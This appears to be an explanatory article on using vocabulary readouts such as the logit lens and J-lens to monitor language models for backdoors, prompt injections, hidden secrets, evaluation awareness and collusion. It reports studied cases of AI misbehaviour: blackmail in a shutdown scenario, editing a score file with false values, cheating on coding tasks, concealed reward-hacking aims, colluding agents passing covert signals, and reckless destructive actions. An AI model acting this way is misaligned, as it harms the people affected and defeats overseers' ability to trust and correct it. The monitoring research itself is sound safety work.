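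The final LayerNorm's bias, which favours frequent words, also affected the scores. Without it, the right token's median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens, which still did worse than the logit lens everywhere. A random order of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median of about 25,000, so something must have systematically pushed the right tokens down in the J-lens ranking.

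One candidate is the constant term that the J-lens lacks. A linear approximation around the average state $\mu$ would be

$$h_{\text{final}} \approx \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{final}}] + J_\ell\,(h_\ell - \mu)$$

whereas the J-lens uses $J_\ell h_\ell$. The difference is a fixed vector, and it could be large in GPT-2, where hidden states share so much of their direction. Adding it back requires only two averages, so this would be easy to test. It might also fill the top of the list with frequent words and hide the intermediate concepts that the J-lens is meant to show.

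This test confirms that the J-lens is a poor way to read off a model's next token, which Gurnee and colleagues had already found on a much larger model. It doesn't test whether the J-lens recovers intermediate steps that the model doesn't output, and GPT-2 Small may compute few of them. The test also used GPT-2, the model family on which the logit lens was developed and works unusually well. The small number of sequences is a weaker explanation for the J-lens's poor result, because on Sonnet 4.5 it beat both other lenses with only 10 prompts.

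The poor result on later tokens is harder to dismiss, but the measure is still strict. It counts only the exact tokens in the text, many of which are function words or word fragments, and it treats J-lens scores as probabilities.

### How the measure picks the winner

How the layers are summarised can reverse a comparison, even when the lens and the target word stay the same. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. One copy brings up whales in its answers when triggered. To detect this, they computed how fine-tuning had changed the weights, found the main directions of change at each layer, and read these directions as words.

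They summarised the rank of the highest-ranked whale-related word over layers 8 to 31 by its best rank in any layer, its median rank over layers, and a combined rank. For the combined rank, they scored every word 1/(60 + rank) at each layer and ranked the words by their total scores. The best rank doesn't separate the three readouts in the table below, because each of them ranks a whale word first in at least one layer. They also trained a concealed version of the backdoor, penalising the model for giving whale words much probability when the trigger is absent.

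| Readout | Median rank | Combined rank | Median rank, concealed | Combined rank, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 48 | 28 | 44 | 17 |
| J-lens | 7 | 43 | 1 | 18 |
| J++-lens | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The J-lens does much better by the median but worse by the combined rank. The pattern was similar across 12 settings, where it improved the median in 10 but rarely improved the combined rank. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that it raises the same unrelated words in many layers, so these words overtake the target when the layers are added up. For the whale backdoor, the J-lens's combined list began with "s", "t", "a", "for" and "who".

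The J++-lens in the last row is a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the averages with weights fitted on questions whose intermediate step is known. It also uses a modified backward pass that reduces noise. It ranked the target higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, although the fitting involved no backdoors. So training a correction doesn't necessarily make it worse at showing what a layer holds. The tuned lens probably skips steps because it is trained to match the final output, and fitting a lens to show the intermediate steps doesn't reward skipping them.

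Frequent words can inflate many of these measures. If most of the correct answers in a test are common tokens, a lens that always lists common tokens first will get a good median rank without using the hidden state. The template lens had a similar fault. It ranked a few words near the top on many texts where they weren't relevant, so Gurnee and colleagues deleted those words from the vocabulary.

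Two checks would catch most such cases. The first counts how many different top words a lens returns across unrelated prompts, which exposed the false improvement on GPT-2. The second compares the target word's rank on its own prompt with its rank on unrelated prompts, because a word that ranks fifth on both gives no information about the prompt.

Measures based on the J-lens alone can also disagree. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compares a concept's rank in the J-lens list with its coefficient in the sparse combination of word vectors that defines the J-space. The two have a rank correlation of only 0.24, and the coefficient is exactly zero for 90.9% of the states. A concept can therefore rank fairly high in the list but not be in the J-space by the stricter definition.

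## What readouts can tell someone who monitors a model

Someone who monitors a model may want an alarm for unusual inputs, evidence of a fact or guess that is in the model's hidden state but not in its output, or an explanation of the model's behavior. An alarm only has to separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones, so the words in the readout needn't mean anything. Evidence of unwritten content requires words that reflect what the hidden state contains. An explanation also requires that this content caused the behavior, which a readout alone can't show.

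### An alarm for prompt injections

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested whether lens readouts could help detect prompt injections. They gave Pythia 12B nine question-answering tasks, with and without an added line telling it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the log probability of each possible answer. They passed these numbers to two standard outlier detectors, isolation forest and local outlier factor, fitted only on normal prompts.

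A detector used for comparison works directly on the middle layer's hidden state, without turning it into words. It measures how far that state lies from the states of normal prompts, allowing for how those states vary.

The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. Each lens has two figures, one for isolation forest and one for local outlier factor.

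| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance | Accuracy, normal → injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.53, 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.71, 0.81 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| MNLI | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.95, 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
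| QNLI | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.62, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.78, 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

The tuned lens is nearly perfect on five of the nine tasks and usually beats the logit lens. But the distance detector matches or beats the tuned lens on eight of the nine, so turning the state into words gained little here. Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the two methods would help, because the distance detector uses only one layer.

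The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well these detectors would work in practice. Every attack used the same sentence, with only the wrong answer changed, and the normal prompts all came from the same task. Real traffic is more varied, and an unusual readout needn't indicate an attack. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that tuned-lens scores can retain irrelevant details of an image, so an odd background might also trigger a detector.

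### Models that keep a secret

To test whether readouts reveal knowledge that a model doesn't state, researchers need to know in advance what that knowledge is. For *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gives hints about its own secret word but never the word itself. The word doesn't appear in the prompt or the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

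The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the model's whole response, removed the tokens the model had written, and kept the top five. The secret was on the list for 35% of responses. For 75% of the models, it was on at least one of ten lists. But ten lists can contain up to 50 different words, and someone who didn't know the secret would have to pick it out. When the researchers took only the top word from each response, the most frequent of these words was the secret for 25% of the models. Another language model that only read the hints reached 80% on the same measure.

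*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added models whose secret is the user's gender and models whose secret is an encoded instruction they follow, and trained both to deny having the secret. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret. On ordinary prompts, a list of logit-lens words improved its guesses in most settings. Lists taken from the original model, before the secret training, gave no improvement or made the guesses worse, except for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. Nearest-token reading sometimes returned words for both genders, which misled the smaller model.

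When the researchers asked for the secret directly, the most effective methods used only the model's text. The researchers either wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, the guesser succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and encoded instructions. The logit lens helped less, because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, and its hidden state may then not contain it. Almost no method worked on the guessing-game models.

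The way such models are trained can also exaggerate how well readouts work. In an earlier draft of this second paper, the researchers trained the guessing-game models only on the game, and reading their internals was unrealistically effective, so they added ten unrelated chat examples for every relevant one. The 20 models in the first paper were trained without unrelated examples, so the 75% figure is probably too high for secrets that a model picks up in ordinary training.

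### Unstated suspicion and hidden aims

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also looks for suspicions that nobody planted in the model. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model writes anything, the J-lens shows "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also shows "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test.

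To see whether this suspicion affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model then called the scenario a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

Nanda doubts that this fully isolates the effect of the suspicion. Removing the directions may just stop the model from writing certain words, and what it writes early in its reasoning affects what it does later. However, about 52 of the original runs didn't mention a test either, and none of them included blackmail. If leaving out those words were enough to produce blackmail in 7% of runs, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing none in 52. That calculation treats the runs as independent, although they share six prompts. The comparison was with the unaltered model, so it also doesn't rule out that general damage from removing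 28 directions contributed to the blackmail.

*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another case, from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model's task was to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. The readout showed "realistic" as the model decided on the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the data look plausible. A monitor who watched the model's actions could have caught the edit without a lens, so the readout mainly adds evidence about intent.

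The J-lens was more useful when Claude Opus 4.5 ignored a set of fabricated search results without explanation. The readout contained "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection. Nanda wouldn't have thought of that on first reading the transcript.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they forced its reply to begin with "I" and often found words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" among the readout's top ten. A normal model showed almost none. But such words were already common in an earlier version of the cheating model, which had only trained on documents about cheating and had not yet learned to cheat through practice. Someone monitoring a model therefore can't tell from a high count whether it cheats or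 has only trained on many documents about cheating.

The other model tries to raise its scores in training by exploiting supposed biases of the reward models that grade its answers, and it hides this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the comparison model, and the logit lens found neither word in the model with the hidden aim. Nanda was impressed by this result but warns that such training may make one narrow topic active in every context. The guessing-game models had the same problem.

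Gurnee and colleagues also gave J-lens readouts to an auditing agent, a copy of Opus 4.6 that had to judge 18 claims about six transcripts. They compared it with an agent that used natural language autoencoders, which generate descriptions of hidden states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues had used these autoencoders in the Opus 4.6 audit (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The two agents scored about the same on four transcripts. On the other two, the J-lens agent scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10, while the autoencoder agent scored 10.0 and 9.9. The test favours the autoencoders because the correct answers came from the earlier autoencoder findings.

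### How distortions become monitoring errors

Common words can hide a rare one in a readout. Suppose that ten common words have a fixed advantage that keeps them in the top ten at some layer, and "fake", which usually ranks about 20,000th, rises to 11th. A monitor who searches only the top ten will miss this change. Searching the top 100 would catch it, but would also let in more irrelevant words.

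A fixed probability threshold can miss a word that still ranks first. In the four-coordinate model used earlier, an outlier lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.60 to 0.34 but left it in first place. An alarm set at 0.5 would go off only at a layer without the outlier.

Early layers often return meaningless words, and with enough readings some of them will look alarming. Suppose a monitor collects the top ten words at 20 noisy layers and 500 positions, then searches these 100,000 entries for 30 alarming words. If the entries were random draws from a vocabulary of 50,000, about 60 would match. In real noise the same few words tend to recur, so the number could be far higher or lower.

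Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving out the noisy layers. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, kept only layers where the J-lens's top ten words sometimes included the model's predicted next token and where the top word stayed the same from one sampled position to the next more often than expected by chance. They also stopped before the layers where the readout becomes a prediction of the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, filter spurious words out of the J++-lens's lists. But a filter that removes a word everywhere also hides it in the texts where it matters.

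The absence of an alarming word doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. In one of the transcripts given to the auditing agent, a user writes in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replies in Russian. The autoencoder findings suggested that the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens agent found no Russian-related words at those positions and concluded that the model had no such representation. There may have been no suitable single token for the concept, or the lens may have missed it. Gurnee and colleagues add that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not pass through the J-space.

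### False alarms when deception is rare

Even an accurate alarm will mostly produce false positives if the thing it looks for is rare. Let $b$ be the share of replies that are deceptive, $s$ the share of deceptive replies that the alarm catches, and $f$ the share of honest replies that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged reply is deceptive is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive, an alarm that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies will flag 90 deceptive replies and 999 honest ones. Only about one in twelve flagged replies is deceptive.

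Measured false-alarm rates for suspicious words can be much higher. Molinari and Bettineschi ran groups of four copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in some runs privately instructed two of them to collude. They then searched the J-lens's top ten words at each of 20 layers, just before the agents replied, for words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. They found at least one such word for 86 of 100 colluding agents, but also for 33 of 100 honest counterparts, which had the same prompt but honest instructions. The list of suspicious words included "wrong", "false" and "bias", which an honest agent might reasonably use when reviewing a biased hiring system, for example.

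The table applies these rates to the same hypothetical 100,000 replies.

| Alarm | Deceptive replies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, 90% caught and 1% false alarms | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Any suspicious word, 86% and 33% | 86 | 32,967 | 0.26% |
| Words of remorse only, 51% and 3% | 51 | 2,997 | 1.7% |

The shorter list does better because honest agents rarely have words such as "regret" in their readouts. But Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from the colluding agents' readouts, so a new set of agents would probably show a smaller difference. Three false alarms in 100 are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

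An alarm can be useful even if only 8% of the replies it flags are deceptive. In the first row, a reviewer would check 1,089 replies instead of 100,000 and would find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. But a flag alone would be a bad basis for concluding that a particular reply is deceptive, or for shutting down a model automatically. For half the flags to be right, the alarm would have to wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 honest replies.

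These rates apply to whole replies. If an alarm has a 1% false-positive rate at each position and someone reads 200 positions, an honest reply has an 87% chance of triggering it at least once, assuming the positions are independent. Neighbouring positions usually aren't, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

### From a suspicious word to an explanation

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-lens is better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. Nanda would use it early in an investigation and treat an interesting word as some evidence, but not conclusive. Nanda also expects many false positives and would like researchers to measure how often they occur.

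An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a prominent word can be a poor guide to what a model does next. They recorded which option Sonnet 4.5 preferred on questions without an accepted answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, as if the model were about to object, but in 88% of cases it still argued for that option.

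Anthropic now reports readings of internal states in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Anthropic writes in the Claude Mythos 5 card that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware these actions are transgressive. In the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic also reports on evaluation awareness, the model's awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect this awareness to a specific choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

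The 43% figure doesn't measure how often vocabulary readouts are right, because interpretability tools also include methods such as autoencoders. It also doesn't measure how much the awareness changes what the model does. cheema criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of this effect's direction or size. A judge can find a plausible link between a readout and a choice, but it takes an intervention to show that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness.

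### Checks before acting on a readout

Someone monitoring a model can first compare its readout with a baseline from neutral text, taken at the same layer and a similar position in the conversation. The neutral text should resemble what the model normally handles. In the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, "fictional" often ranked highly when Sonnet 4.5 played a character, so if the baseline had no role-play, ordinary role-play would look like suspicion of a test. If the worry is that training has introduced a hidden aim, the same model before that training is a useful second baseline, as it was in the work on secrets.

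A monitor can then compare a word's rank with its usual rank. If a word ranks $r$th, and $k$ of $n$ neutral texts rank it $r$th or better, then

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{n + 1}$$

estimates how often neutral text would produce such a high rank. Suppose that "the" ranks first and "fake" ranks 40th. If "the" also ranks first in 899 of 999 neutral texts, its $p$ is 0.9. If "fake" reaches 40th place in only 4 of them, its $p$ is 0.005, so it is much more informative than the word at the top of the list. This takes account of a word's fixed advantage at each layer without the need to decide whether to subtract the average state.

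Showing that a false-alarm rate is very low requires a large baseline. If an alarm never goes off in $n$ neutral texts, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below one in 1,100 would therefore take about 3,300 neutral texts with no false alarms.

Comparing a word's score with the scores of neutral words is no substitute for measuring it on neutral texts. To measure evaluation awareness, Gurnee and colleagues average the log probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtract the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "guitar". This cancels anything that raises all the logits equally, but it doesn't remove any tendency for "fictional" to score higher than the unrelated words in every text. Of the 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher than real coding sessions, but only 10 scored higher than ordinary conversations.

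Word scores also need testing on each model. Molinari and Bettineschi scored 18 collusion-related words against 32 neutral ones such as "apple" and "chair". The AUROC for detecting collusion was 0.984 on Llama-3.3-70B but 0.395 on GPT-OSS-20B, worse than guessing. When they instead looked for concepts that two agents shared with each other more than with the rest of the group, the average AUROC over four models rose from 0.745 to 0.921. This method's AUROC fell to 0.519 when the agents had different roles, because honest agents no longer provided a fair comparison.

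Agreement between lenses is useful only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that, in the hypothetical example with 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, a second lens has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first lens's. It would also raise 81 of the correct flags and about 10 of the false ones, so 89% of the flags raised by both lenses would be right. If it instead repeated half of the first lens's false alarms, only 14% would be right. The logit lens and the J-lens use the same unembedding matrix, so some of their errors probably coincide. Nanda points out that the J-lens and natural language autoencoders also share a dependence on the structure of the model's embedding space.

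The last check is to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes. Molinari and Bettineschi did this in a card game where one agent passes hidden information about the card count to another through casual remarks. They swapped the "HOT" and "Negative" directions in the receiving agent's state but did not touch the position that produces the answer. The agent then read 57% of negative counts as hot, compared with 2% without the swap. Swapping random pairs of words at the same strength never raised that rate above 2%.

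For the blackmail test, a similar control would remove 28 unrelated directions. Another would leave the hidden states alone but stop the model from writing the 28 words, which would test Nanda's objection directly. If blackmail became as common as in the original test, what the model wrote could explain the original result without an unstated suspicion.
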